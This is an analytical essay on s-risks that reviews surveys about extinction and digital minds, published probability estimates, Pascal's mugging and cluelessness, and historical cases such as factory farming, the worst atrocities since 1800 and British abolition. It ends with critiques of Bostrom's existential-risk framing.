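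Since people's answers depend on how good the future would be, they might well change in the other direction if it would be terrible. None of the five versions described a future full of suffering, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would regard extinction as the lesser evil in that case. Testing this would be the obvious experiment for someone who works on s-risks.

More recent surveys suggest that such judgements may have little effect on people's priorities. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed 185 Americans and 143 people in China. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. They said the chance would have to be 30% and 40%, respectively, before preventing extinction became society's highest priority. In a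 separate American sample, reducing the risk of extinction ranked sixth out of eight causes, below law and order and above transportation.

The researchers then tried to change people's minds. They first asked some participants about a threat to a city of one million people, so that the larger stakes of extinction would stand out. This cut the median probability that participants required from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave extinction no higher priority when comparing it directly with healthcare or education. A lesson of 10 to 15 minutes on expected value did not change their priorities either. The case for s-risks also often rests on a modest probability multiplied by enormous stakes, so it would probably meet the same resistance, whether or not it is sound.

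### What experts expect of digital minds

Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The respondents included specialists in digital minds, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and counted only those whose capacity for welfare was at least roughly that of a typical human.

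The median participant gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle. The median estimate of the chance that someone will have created one was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

Caviola and Saad asked participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and then to predict what would happen next. The median participant expected digital minds to have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years. Participants also expected the public to greatly underestimate this capacity. Many thought that people would create almost none of these minds on purpose, while many others thought that almost all would be deliberate creations. Whether the minds are created on purpose matters for the incidental path, because people who don't know they are making a mind won't design it to be happy.

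Participants also predicted the total welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first one is created, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). The 52 people who answered gave an average of 4.4, slightly above neutral, and 20% expected a negative total. The optimists thought developers might design contented systems, perhaps because happier ones would work or sell better. The pessimists mentioned neglect, mistreatment and monotonous work, and some worried that training could be intensely unpleasant.

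The 20% is the share of participants who expected a negative total, not the probability of one, so multiplying it by the 65% chance of digital minds does not give a 13% chance of disaster. Nor would a negative total in the first decade be an s-risk. A billion humans' worth of welfare is equivalent to about an eighth of humanity today, and even if all of it were misery, ten years of it would be far less than all the suffering in Earth's past. A positive total wouldn't rule out an s-risk in the longer run either, since s-risks concern gross suffering, before any happiness is subtracted.

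The sample probably contains too many people who take digital minds seriously, as Caviola and Saad warn, because they recruited partly through research groups on the subject. But the participants' views on timing weren't unusual. In a larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), the median AI researcher and the median member of the American public both gave a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050. No survey of this kind seems to have asked for the probability of an s-risk.

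### Published probabilities of an s-risk

Few people who write about s-risks have said how likely they are, and there doesn't appear to be a published number for the probability of an s-risk under either definition. The nearest things to one are:

| Who | What they were judging | How likely |
|---|---|---|
| Tomasik (2011) | Space colonisation causes more suffering than it reduces | About 70% |
| Daniel (2017) | An s-risk under the early definition | Not much less likely than extinction caused by AI |
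| Sotala, in his podcast interview | Extreme suffering, in the opinion of some colleagues | Perhaps more likely than extinction, on certain assumptions |
| A participant in the online discussion of Daniel's talk | S-risks in general | About 100 times less likely than extinction |
| 80,000 Hours (2022 or later) | Outcomes worse than extinction | Much less likely than extinction |
| DiGiovanni (2023 or later) | The worst s-risks | Much less likely than extinction |

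Some of these people may not disagree, because they were judging different things. For example, someone who expects humanity to spread wildlife across the galaxy should think an s-risk in the early sense fairly likely, but might consider a universe of deliberate torture almost impossible.

Coleman and colleagues cite a survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk, whose median estimate was a 6% chance of extinction this century. Combining that estimate with the opinions above gives a sense of scale. If s-risks are 100 times less likely than extinction, their probability is 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,700. If they are nearly as likely, it is several per cent. These figures are very rough, because the 6% covers only this century and an s-risk could come much later. But even the lower figure isn't tiny compared with the risks people insure against.

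### Pascal's mugging

Critics of this kind of reasoning often compare it to a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks you for $100 and promises to return tomorrow with a quadrillion dollars. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a trillion. The expected payment is then $1,000, so it seems that you should give him the money. If you trust him less, he can offset your doubt by promising more. Anyone who makes a large enough promise can therefore exploit a person who always maximizes expected value.

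An argument about s-risks can take the same form. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of preventing the suffering of 10^25 beings. In expectation it helps ten billion of them, more than the number of people now alive, so it seems to outrank any ordinary charity.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* discusses the common defence of ignoring extremely small probabilities. Nobody knows where to draw the line, and one in a million seems as arbitrary as one in a billion. The result also depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. As an invented example, suppose ten independent paths lead to an s-risk, each with a 0.5% chance. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 4.9%. Someone who ignored every probability below 1% would dismiss each path and overlook a combined risk well above that threshold.

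The Center for Reducing Suffering relies on this point in its reply to the mugging objection. The point is weaker if the paths share a condition. If either all ten happened or none did, the total would be only 0.5%. Most realistic cases lie between these extremes. In the table, each path always has a 0.5% chance overall, but in the last three rows the paths all need the same condition, such as large-scale space settlement.

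| Chance of the shared condition | Chance of each path if the condition holds | Chance that at least one path happens |
|---|---|---|
| No shared condition | n/a | 4.9% |
| 10% | 5% | 4.0% |
| 1% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |

A shared condition therefore seriously weakens the many-paths argument only if the condition is very unlikely. If the experts in the survey are roughly right, the existence of digital minds probably isn't very unlikely. Nobody has asked them about the other conditions, such as lasting indifference or a failure to restrain cruel rulers.

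The argument is also limited, because ten paths can raise the total to at most ten times the chance of the likeliest one. If each had a one-in-a-trillion chance, the total would still be no more than one in a hundred billion. So the argument works only if the individual probabilities aren't minuscule, and the center argues separately that they aren't. Its reason is that the causes of s-risks, such as cruelty and indifference, are already familiar, and new technology and a much larger population could make the results far worse. The mugger's promise has no comparable support, since nobody has ever seen a stranger turn $100 into a quadrillion. But evidence that a cause exists isn't evidence that it will operate on an astronomical scale, and the center accepts that nobody can calculate a precise probability.

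A donor can face a Pascalian choice even when a disaster is likely, if their money will almost certainly make no difference. Suppose the chance of an s-risk is 1%, and the 50 or so people who work on the problem can together cut that chance by a tenth. Each of them then has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of preventing an s-risk, which is small but better than the chance of winning most lotteries. If they can cut it by only a millionth, each person's chance is 1 in 5 billion. The number of paths to an s-risk and the familiarity of the causes don't help to decide between these figures.

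A more basic problem may be that the far future has no expected value at all, as Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future*. Under some probability distributions, the likelihood of very good and very bad outcomes falls too slowly as they become more extreme, so the calculation never settles on an average. He thinks the evidence supports such a distribution for the future, and proposes a new extension of expected value theory that still lets people compare their options. If he is right about the distribution, the later definition of an s-risk also needs to change, because expected future suffering would be infinite and no finite amount could be significant in comparison.

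### Cluelessness

Philosophers use the word "cluelessness" for our inability to tell which actions will make the far future better. Some of it seems harmless, since we have no reason to think that helping someone across the road is more likely to lead to a distant tyranny than not helping them. In the harder cases, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, there are good reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them.

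Such cases are common in work on s-risks. A campaign to make people care about digital minds might protect those minds, or it might backfire, for instance by showing a blackmailer what to threaten. Suppose the good and bad effects would be equally large. If the chance of backfiring is 30%, the expected benefit is 70% − 30%, or 40% of the full effect. If the chance is 60%, the expected harm is 20% of the full effect. Someone who knows only that the chance is between 30% and 60% can't tell whether to support or oppose the campaign.

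One reply is DiGiovanni's argument about lock-in, which doesn't require people to predict so far ahead. Another option is to leave later generations better prepared, but he admits that a change meant to help them reduce s-risks might hinder them.

Vinding (2022) gives a broader reply in *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies*. A chess player can't foresee how a game will end, because the number of possible games is enormous, but some strategies are still much better than others. He finds the same pattern in politics, sport, business and engineering. He accepts that the uncertainty is greater for someone who aims to help all sentient beings, but thinks some strategies are still reasonably robust, such as making societies more able and willing to cooperate and compromise. He adds that excessive hesitation has downsides, as overconfidence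 does.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because chess players learn from finished games. They know to protect the king because players who don't keep losing. Nobody has seen how a galactic civilisation turns out. People have plenty of experience showing that cooperation prevents wars and helps solve shared problems, but none showing that it makes astronomical suffering less likely. Cooperation might even make it more likely, if a peaceful civilisation settled space sooner and took farm animals with it.

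Defenders of cluelessness argue that a sensible rule of thumb isn't enough, and that anyone who prefers an action for its effects on all beings must have grounds to expect better consequences overall, including consequences nobody has thought of. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* treats this demand much as most philosophers treat radical scepticism. We can't prove to a determined sceptic that the outside world exists, but we don't have to give up our beliefs unless the sceptic's argument convinces us. On this view, people should use their best judgement, knowing it may be wrong, instead of suspending it.

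Cluelessness is as much a problem for the long-term argument for preventing extinction as it is for work on s-risks. But a project that prevents a pandemic also saves people alive today, which is a good reason to support it even if its effects in a million years are unknowable. Research on threats between future AI systems has far less near-term benefit. Someone who finds the cluelessness objection convincing and cares mainly about suffering would probably do better to help people and animals who are suffering now.

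## Historical cases used as evidence

No s-risk has ever happened, but people have caused suffering on a large scale many times. Writers on s-risks study these smaller disasters to learn which motives and institutions produced them, and whether anyone predicted or stopped them.

### Factory farming

The number of land animals killed for food rose from about 10 billion a year around 1970 to about 70 billion by 2020, doubling roughly every 18 years. The human population grew much more slowly, so the number killed per person rose from fewer than three a year to about nine.

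Factory farming developed without anyone needing to want animals to suffer. Breeders developed chickens that grew faster, and farmers learned to keep thousands of them in one building. Meat became cheaper, and people bought more of it. A farmer who gave the animals more space had higher costs than his competitors, and most customers never saw the difference. This is why factory farming is the usual model of an incidental s-risk. Digital workers could come to suffer in much the same way, because technology would make beings that can suffer cheap to produce, and treating them well would cost more.

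The case is strong evidence that ordinary people will tolerate enormous suffering for the sake of small savings, even in rich democracies that punish cruelty to pets.

The comparison is looser in other respects. Farmers took over animals that could already feel pain, whereas the developers of digital minds might be able to leave pain out. But nobody yet knows how to recognise distress in a program, while anyone who visits a farm can recognise it in a pig. Factory farming also hasn't existed long enough to show whether such systems become permanent. Ben West's argument about laziness suggests that cell-grown meat could replace it, in which case technology will have ended a disaster it caused.

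The number of animals killed is also a rough guide to how much they suffer. A chicken raised for meat lives about six weeks and a laying hen more than a year, so a million deaths can involve very different amounts of suffering. If wild animals count towards Earth's past suffering, factory farming falls far short of an s-risk under the early definition.

### The worst atrocities since 1800

The most detailed historical study in the field concerns deliberate killing. Althaus and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, argue that the same cast of mind contributed to most of the worst atrocities of the last two centuries. They call it the "fanatical triad":

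1. Absolute certainty about facts and morals, usually because some book, leader or party cannot be wrong.
2. A division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them".
3. Willingness to use any means, including mass violence.

The most dangerous fanatics have all three traits. A Nazi who lacked the first would remain open to changing his mind, and one who lacked the third might hate his enemies without hurting them. Althaus and colleagues found all three traits together in fascist ethno-nationalism, totalitarian communism and religious fundamentalism.

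They collected 116 cases of intentional mass killing since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, and ranked them by deaths. The list leaves out accidental famines and pandemics. They judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten deadliest, meaning it was at least among the few most important causes. The table shows most of the ten.

| Atrocity | Main driver, in their judgement | How they counted it |
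|---|---|---|
| Second World War | Fanaticism | Three separate entries |
| Stalin's Soviet Union | Fanaticism | Intentional deaths |
| Mao's China | Fanaticism | Leaves out about 30 million deaths in the Great Leap Forward famine |
| Taiping Rebellion (China) | Fanaticism | Over 20 million deaths, perhaps half from direct violence |
| Dungan Revolt (China) | Fanaticism | Especially uncertain toll, perhaps half from direct violence |
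| King Leopold II's Congo | Greed, with colonial racism | Includes disease and starvation |
| First World War | Competition between powers, with fervent nationalism | Intentional deaths |

The ten worst of the 116 events killed 181 million people, 68% of the 266 million who died in all of them. That is a good reason to study those ten closely, but it also means that the main finding depends on about ten cases, several of which share causes.

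Althaus and colleagues then classified the events that killed more than 500,000 people, which together killed 253 million, by type of regime and by motive:

| Who did the killing | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes | 76 million | 30% |
| Democracies | n/a | Under 3% |
| Fanatical actors, under any regime | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors, under any regime | 40 million | 16% |

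Althaus and colleagues treat fanaticism as a concern separate from totalitarianism, even though almost 80% of the deaths caused by fanatics occurred under totalitarian regimes. They argue that the beliefs usually came first. Hitler published *Mein Kampf* in 1925, years before he took power, and Lenin was advocating a "war of extermination" in 1906. Althaus and colleagues also think a fanatic with a powerful enough AI could do immense harm without controlling a state.

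### How much the table proves

Several choices affect the figure of eight in ten, and Althaus and colleagues acknowledge most of them. Counting the Second World War once would remove two fanatical entries and add the next two atrocities to the list, so the figure could fall as low as six. Adjusting for the size of the world's population would probably add the Napoleonic Wars, which they attribute mainly to ordinary rivalry between powers, and reduce the figure to seven.

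Counting only intentional deaths matters more. It excludes the famines in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, even though colonial rule and laissez-faire economics made them worse. It also excludes the famine of the Great Leap Forward, on the grounds that Mao's government believed its farming theories and didn't mean to starve anyone. The count includes the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because evidence suggests that Stalin deliberately made it worse. The Atlantic and the Arab slave trades each killed over 15 million people, but mostly before 1800.

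Adding these deaths to the 253 million gives a rough idea of how much the exclusions matter:

| What the total includes | Total deaths | Share caused by fanatics |
|---|---|---|
| The study's own events | 253 million | 69% |
| Plus both sets of famines, with the Great Leap Forward classed as fanatical | About 311 million | 66% |
| Plus both sets of famines, with neither classed as fanatical | About 311 million | 56% |
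| Plus both slave trades as well, with none of the additions classed as fanatical | About 341 million | 51% |

The last row isn't a fair comparison, because it adds deaths from slavery before 1800 but no other atrocities from that period. Fanaticism is a leading cause of mass death in every row, but greed, neglect and bad theories account for a much larger share than the original list suggests.

A critic told the study's lead author that it was circular to select intentional killings and then find that fanatics did most of them. In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the lead author replies that people can also kill on purpose for land, resources or personal glory, and that fanaticism was not a main cause in two of the ten entries. This refutes the charge of circularity, but the selection still raises the share of deaths caused by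 fanatics because it excludes the kind that indifference tends to cause.

The study selected intentional killings because they reveal what people want for its own sake. It argues that as technology gives people more control over the world, disease and famine should decline, and what remains will increasingly be what powerful people want. The dramatic fall in deaths from infectious disease and starvation since 1800 fits this prediction. Factory farming doesn't, because unintended suffering grew even as technology gave farmers far more control over animals' lives. Althaus and colleagues call factory farming arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time, but left it out of the count for methodological and practical reasons.

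Another reader on the Forum raised a related objection about wild animals, whose suffering he estimated at between a thousand and a quadrillion times worse than any ideological atrocity. The reply is that people who love wilderness don't want animals to suffer, so they might accept a bargain that kept the wilderness and removed the suffering, whereas a fanatic would refuse to bargain. This may be true of an advanced civilisation that offers such bargains, but for now most people still buy factory-farmed meat, even though stopping would require only a modest sacrifice.

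### Conquest, power and liberal violence

A reader of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* on the website LessWrong proposed that the underlying cause of atrocities is an imbalance of power rather than fanaticism. Removing fanaticism from the world would prevent the next Hitler, he argued, but not the next Genghis Khan, because the Mongols killed to build an empire and didn't need to think their enemies evil. The Mongols had a very effective way of fighting, and European colonisers had better technology than the people whose land they took. He thought such imbalances would harm just as many people without ideology.

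The author replied that Genghis Khan may have believed heaven had destined him to rule, and that anyone who resisted was therefore an enemy. The reader found this weak because the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions. The author also argued that a large imbalance of power can reduce war, since the weaker side gives in. He cited the years from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States was far stronger than any rival and there were few large wars.

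These two claims are compatible. Overwhelming power may make fighting less common and still leave the weak with no protection from the strong. Farm animals are in this position, and there has never been a war over their treatment. For s-risks, the lack of protection seems more important, because the most likely victims couldn't fight back.

Statistical work offers some support to both sides. *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran, 2021) uses data from 1800 to 2020 and a model in which groups kill both to gain territory and because they identify with their own side. It finds that religion, ethnicity and political ideology are all associated with mass atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. Identity therefore seems to matter in addition to conquest, but these associations can't show that removing the ideology would have prevented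 the killing.

A Chinese-Indonesian sociologist objected on the Forum that the study focuses on the wrong source of danger. Between 500,000 and a million people died in the anti-communist killings in Indonesia in 1965–66, with encouragement and intelligence from Western governments that saw themselves as rational and liberal. The author agreed that the United States bears substantial responsibility, but attributed the killings largely to fanatical anti-communism and called them a failure of democracies to live up to their principles.

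Other readers pointed out that communists also say Stalin betrayed communist principles. If a liberal government's crimes count as fanaticism while a communist government's crimes count against communism, hardly any evidence could count against the theory. The author replied that liberal states commit such crimes by evading their own safeguards, and a free press and independent courts can later expose them, whereas a Leninist party that abolishes those safeguards is carrying out its programme. This distinction is reasonable, but it concerns which system is safer and doesn't settle whether the killings in Indonesia should be classed as fanatical. Even at the higher figure, those killings make up less than half a percent of the 266 million deaths, so reclassifying them would barely change the totals.

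### Deaths as a measure of suffering

Althaus and colleagues used deaths as their measure because historians can count them, at least roughly. They acknowledge that torture is probably more relevant to s-risks, and give North Korea as an example of what a death toll can miss. The regime has killed a few hundred thousand people in recent decades, too few to put it near the top of the list. But most of its 26 million inhabitants live in misery. Thirty years of that is about 780 million person-years of hardship, and a death toll includes only the people who die of it.

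In a ranking by suffering, slavery and long dictatorships would therefore probably move up relative to short wars, because their victims survive for years. Victims of s-risks would also survive for years, and might never die.

No past atrocity comes close to endless torment, so the study adds a survey about whether people want it. The researchers asked 1,084 people in six countries about punishing evil people. They counted those who said that people should create hell if it didn't exist, that evil people should suffer unbearable pain "forever", and that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% gave all three answers, and in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% did.

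Requiring three consistent answers makes it less likely that these people misread a question. But if the samples were equal, each country had only about 180 respondents, so each national figure could easily be wrong by five percentage points. Respondents also faced no consequences for telling a researcher that hell should exist. The survey shows that the wish for such punishment is fairly common, but no one in the historical record had the means to carry it out.

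### Malevolent leaders

An earlier paper, *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020), concentrated on the leaders' personalities. Althaus and Baumann observe that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of history's greatest catastrophes. They argue that such people could worsen international conflict and, with advanced technology, cause extinction or an s-risk. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* adds a fourth trait, Machiavellianism, which is a readiness to manipulate others. Psychologists call the four traits together the "dark tetrad". Althaus and Baumann suggest developing better measures of these traits, which might help keep people who have them out of power.

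The later study treats malevolence and fanaticism as separate but overlapping dangers. The serial killer Ted Bundy, for example, had little or no ideology, and many fanatics die for a cause, which self-centred people rarely do. But the leaders of fanatical movements almost always had dark traits. Althaus and colleagues give Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot as examples.

Hitler, Stalin and Mao serve as evidence both that cruel personalities cause catastrophes and that fanatical ideas do. Because there are so few cases and nearly all involve both causes, researchers can't tell from them how much each contributed. This would matter if, for example, a screening test caught sadists but missed sincere fanatics.

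The argument also requires an estimate of how common such traits are among leaders who did no unusual harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there have been 1,000 national leaders, that ten caused catastrophes, and that nine of those ten had dark traits. If 200 of the 1,000 had the traits, 4.5% of leaders with them caused a catastrophe, compared with about 0.1% of the others, a ratio of 36 to 1. If 700 had them, the rates are about 1.3% and 0.3%, a ratio of about 4 to 1. The traits are a danger sign in both cases, but a much better one in the first. Hindsight also makes it harder to count leaders with these traits, because a biographer who knows that a man ordered mass killings will find sadism in his childhood more easily than one who doesn't.

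### Disasters that few people expected

Vinding, in *Beware underestimating the probability of very bad outcomes*, uses history to argue against a different error, confidence that humanity is becoming steadily wiser and kinder. Germany in 1900 had colonies, widespread antisemitism and harsh policies towards its Polish minority, but it was still very far from the Germany of 1942, when the Nazi leadership approved the plan to exterminate Europe's Jews. Vinding suspects that an average German in 1900 would have thought such a future very unlikely, and quotes the historian Shulamit Volkov, who asked why it was so hard to see the disaster approaching.

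Vinding's second example is the Buddhist monk Shantideva (c. 685–763), who wrote a guide to compassion for all sentient beings that included arguments as well as exhortations. Vinding takes the thirteen centuries of war and cruelty that followed as evidence that good arguments for compassion spread less easily than many people hope. He says his own experience of campaigning for animals has also made him more pessimistic about such arguments.

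The third example is the most relevant to s-risks. Lewis Gompertz (1824) and J. Howard Moore (1906) argued against exploiting animals before factory farming existed. Both expected things to improve, and Moore predicted that views like his would one day "represent Public Opinion and Law". Neither seems to have considered that people might treat animals far worse, and on a far greater scale. Vinding concludes that an early and convincing argument may not be enough to prevent an atrocity, and that reformers who concentrate on the abuses of their own time can overlook larger ones to come.

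These examples are good evidence against confidence about the future, but they are a weaker guide to how likely a terrible future is, because history also has good surprises. An English merchant in 1700 would probably have been as astonished to learn that Britain would abolish slavery as a German in 1900 would have been to learn of the Holocaust. Someone who takes both surprises seriously should expect a wider range of futures, good and bad. Whether they should also expect worse futures on average depends on how often each kind of surprise happens, which a handful of striking examples can't show. Critics who call the field's use of history too thin have a point here, at least.

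### How Britain came to abolish slavery

The abolition of slavery is the main case people study for reasons to hope. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) investigates what led Britain to abolish the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself later, in order to find lessons for campaigns against animal farming. It was published by the Sentience Institute, which researches how people come to care about more kinds of beings. Most people now think farming animals is normal and necessary, as people thought of slavery for most of history. The historian Robert Fogel says slavery "stood above criticism for 3,000 years".

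Anthis and Anthis chose this case partly because the movement succeeded and left good records, which makes it convenient to study but a poor sample. A tactic that appears in nearly every successful campaign may also appear in nearly every failed one, as petitions probably do, and then campaigners can learn very little from its use in the successful ones. Failed movements also leave fewer records, so the bias toward successful movements is difficult to correct.

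Comparing several movements can reduce the problem. *Key lessons from social movement history* looks for findings that recur across five Sentience Institute studies and some by other researchers. It recommends that animal advocates focus more on changing institutions and less on persuading individuals to change their diet, and look for ways to make progress without first winning over the public. It also advises the young movement for artificial minds to focus first on becoming credible. Agreement across several cases is better evidence than one case, but if all the cases are movements that gained ground, the comparison has the same bias.

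Historians also disagree about why abolition happened when it did. In the Asterisk interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown describes how a group formed in the late 1780s to persuade the British authorities to end the slave trade. He thinks the American Revolution and its aftermath made this possible by changing political and moral values, but he doesn't say that the Revolution caused the movement. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) looks to the economy instead, using the British movement to study how changes in the way a society produces things affect its values. If the timing depended on a distant war or on industrialisation, modern campaigners could use the abolitionists' methods and still not get the same results.

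Abolition is also a difficult precedent to apply because enslaved people helped bring it about. Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses charities that help animals, points out that an armed uprising led to the founding of Haiti in 1804, and that a failed revolt in Demerara in the 1820s later made British opinion more favourable to emancipation. Before 1807, a few former slaves, such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, also influenced the public through their books and speeches. Farm animals cannot organise revolts or argue for their own freedom. Digital minds might be able to speak, but their owners could train them not to complain.

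An article from the Open University instead describes the British campaign as "abolitionism from above", run by middle-class liberals with little connection to the experience of former slaves, and concludes that it is a poor model for people who want to abolish prisons today. But if animals and digital minds can't organise, any reform for them has to come from above, and the closest precedent would be a movement in which the victims played a small part. How closely the British campaign fits depends on how much the uprisings contributed, which these accounts don't settle.

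Even on the most hopeful reading, reform was slow. Britain banned the transatlantic slave trade about 300 years after it began in the early sixteenth century. If a future civilisation took as long to notice that its digital workers were suffering, the number of victims could be astronomical by then.

### From past disasters to an astronomical scale

All of these cases are tiny compared with an s-risk. The ten worst atrocities since 1800 together killed fewer people than the number of land animals humans now kill in a day. An argument from these cases to s-risks has to assume that something about the past will continue even as populations and technology change radically.

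Suppose a regime mistreats 5% of its subjects. With eight billion subjects, that is 400 million victims, and with 10^20 digital minds it is 5 × 10^18. Nothing in the historical record shows that the share would stay at 5% as the population grew. It might fall to zero if a civilisation that large had the resources to treat everyone well, or rise if nobody could resist.

History is more useful for testing individual steps. It shows that indifference can sustain suffering for decades, that people will sometimes hurt others on principle, and that a society can deteriorate badly within a lifetime. The Center for Reducing Suffering stresses in its reply to Pascal's mugging that these causes are familiar. But we can't tell from their familiarity how often they would lead to disaster in conditions that have never existed, such as a world with superintelligent AI.

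### Has violence declined?

Someone more optimistic can appeal to history too. On this reading, which the psychologist Steven Pinker made popular, violence has fallen enormously over the long run. Althaus and colleagues cite estimates by Thomson and Halstead that appear to support this:

| Society or period | Violent deaths per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherers | 103–124 |
| Early farming societies and subsistence farmers | 277–595 |
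| The twentieth century, including both world wars | 75 |
| Developed democracies today, homicide only | 1–5 |

The last row leaves out war, so it isn't quite comparable with the others. On these figures, violence at least doubled when people took up farming, so the improvement wasn't steady. But even the century of the Holocaust comes out less violent per person than the societies before it, which is hard to reconcile with the view that modern technology mainly makes people more destructive.

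In the online discussion *Not Very Cheering* (2011), a commenter argues that death tolls from more than a few centuries ago are guesswork, so comparing them with modern ones means little. He mentions a city that reappears in the records as a major centre of trade about fifteen years after the Mongols supposedly killed its entire population. Exaggerated tolls of this kind would make the past look more violent than it was, and the decline in violence look steeper.

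The worst disasters are also rare, so a long quiet period is weak evidence that the danger has passed. If the Second World War counts as one event, the list of the worst atrocities since 1800 contains eight, or about one every 28 years. Nothing comparable has happened since Mao died in 1976. But if such events happened at random at that constant rate, a 50-year period would still have about a 17% chance of containing none.

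A falling rate of violent death is also less reassuring about s-risks because they are defined by total suffering. If a trillion people had a violent death rate of only 1 per 100,000, ten million would die violently every year. An early farming population of ten million, at the highest rate in the table, would have had about 60,000 such deaths a year. The estimates also cover only humans. In the fifty years up to 2020, while people in rich democracies were unusually safe, the number of land animals killed for food rose sevenfold.

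A second optimistic argument is that cruel systems tend to fail. Althaus and colleagues make this case at length, though they worry about fanaticism. Dogma leads to bad decisions, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Nazis' rejection of "Jewish physics", which hindered their nuclear programme. Fanatics also find it hard to keep allies, because they regard so many people as enemies. Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan lost their wars, and the Soviet Union collapsed. Althaus and colleagues count only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as clearly under fanatical rule today, with a combined 2% or so of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output.

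The study also includes counterevidence. Hitler and Stalin cooperated for almost two years, and both regimes built advanced weapons by allowing practical thinking where it was useful. Measures of democracy have declined since about 2004. If fanatics gained control of a superintelligent AI early enough, they could lock in their values before they suffered the consequences of their bad decisions.

Totalitarian regimes may also have failed because of conditions that won't last. Foreign armies destroyed the Nazi regime, and economic exhaustion and internal pressure helped bring down the Soviet Union. A government that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies, and AI could protect it from its own population.

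## The charge that the field neglects the history of suffering

In *Calamity Theory* (2021), Schuster and Woods, two scholars of literature and the environment, argue that existential risk researchers, above all Bostrom, pay far too little attention to the suffering that has already happened. Researchers on s-risks share many of that field's methods but focus on suffering, so the charge could be right about one group but not the other.

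### "Mere ripples"

The book's first chapter, *Endgame Philosophy*, quotes a sentence from Bostrom's 2002 paper. Bostrom grants that past catastrophes were tragic for the people they struck, but writes that from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Schuster and Woods call this callous and think it comes close to excusing centuries of violence against oppressed peoples on the grounds that something called humanity survived.

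Schuster and Woods also object to a graph in Bostrom's 2013 paper, which shows the world's population rising from 1900 to 2010. In the caption, Bostrom notes that the Spanish flu, the two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register". This is true, but it follows mostly from the scale. On a graph ten centimetres high that reaches seven billion people, six million deaths come to less than a tenth of a millimetre. The graph also can't show suffering that people survive. It supports the narrow claim that humanity's numbers recovered. Schuster and Woods accept that Bostrom isn't denying what the victims went through, but they object that he presents a debatable judgement about which disasters matter as if it followed from the data.

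A population graph is an even worse guide to s-risks. Most s-risks would create new beings who suffer, so the population would rise steeply during the disaster, as the number of farmed animals has since 1970.

Schuster and Woods also dispute Bostrom's view of genocide as a local disaster that destroys a people but leaves humanity as a whole intact. They argue that every genocide threatens the species, because it shows that nothing in human nature stops people from destroying one another. They also draw on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who described the concentration camps as laboratories for changing human nature. People who commit genocide want to remove some ways of being human from the world for good. This closely resembles permanently curtailing humanity's potential, which is the second half of Bostrom's definition.

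The argument about permanence works better for a regime that might have won than for one that lost. Bostrom treated a Nazi-style empire as something humanity could endure, but only on the assumption that it lasted ten years. A permanent one could easily count as an existential catastrophe under his definition. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how close such regimes came to becoming permanent, which is a question for historians.

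Bostrom's classification has more trouble with losses that add up. Schuster and Woods quote the Indigenous activist Winona LaDuke, who says that over 2,000 Indigenous nations have gone extinct in the western hemisphere. Each was a local loss, so none was an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, however many there were. The definition of an s-risk could have a similar gap if "event" means a single episode. Knutsson avoids this by starting from "personal disasters", a psychiatric term that covers bereavement, serious illness and the experience of famine. He counts a great many personal disasters as a large-scale disaster, even if they happen in different places and go on for years.

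### What the search counts show

Bostrom has often said that academics neglect human extinction. In 2013 he reported that Scopus, a database of academic publications, listed 900 papers on dung beetles but fewer than 50 on human extinction. Schuster and Woods did a similar search in March 2020 using more search terms. They also searched JSTOR, which holds mainly humanities and social science research.

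| Search term | Scopus | JSTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 100 | 66,809 |
| Genocide | 7,166 | 43,926 |
| Extinction | 138,280 | 134,089 |
| Existential risk | A little over 100 | A little over 100 |
| Dung beetles | 2,103 | n/a |

Scopus listed about 72 papers on genocide for every one on human extinction. Schuster and Woods conclude that Bostrom finds so little research because he searches for his own narrow terms. They in turn accuse existential risk studies of a "stunning lack of attention" to research, activism and human rights work on genocide.

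The paper counts show that a large literature on genocide exists, but not whether researchers on existential risk read it, so they can't establish that the field neglects the history of suffering. They even support Bostrom's original complaint, since papers on dung beetles still outnumbered papers on human extinction by about 21 to 1.

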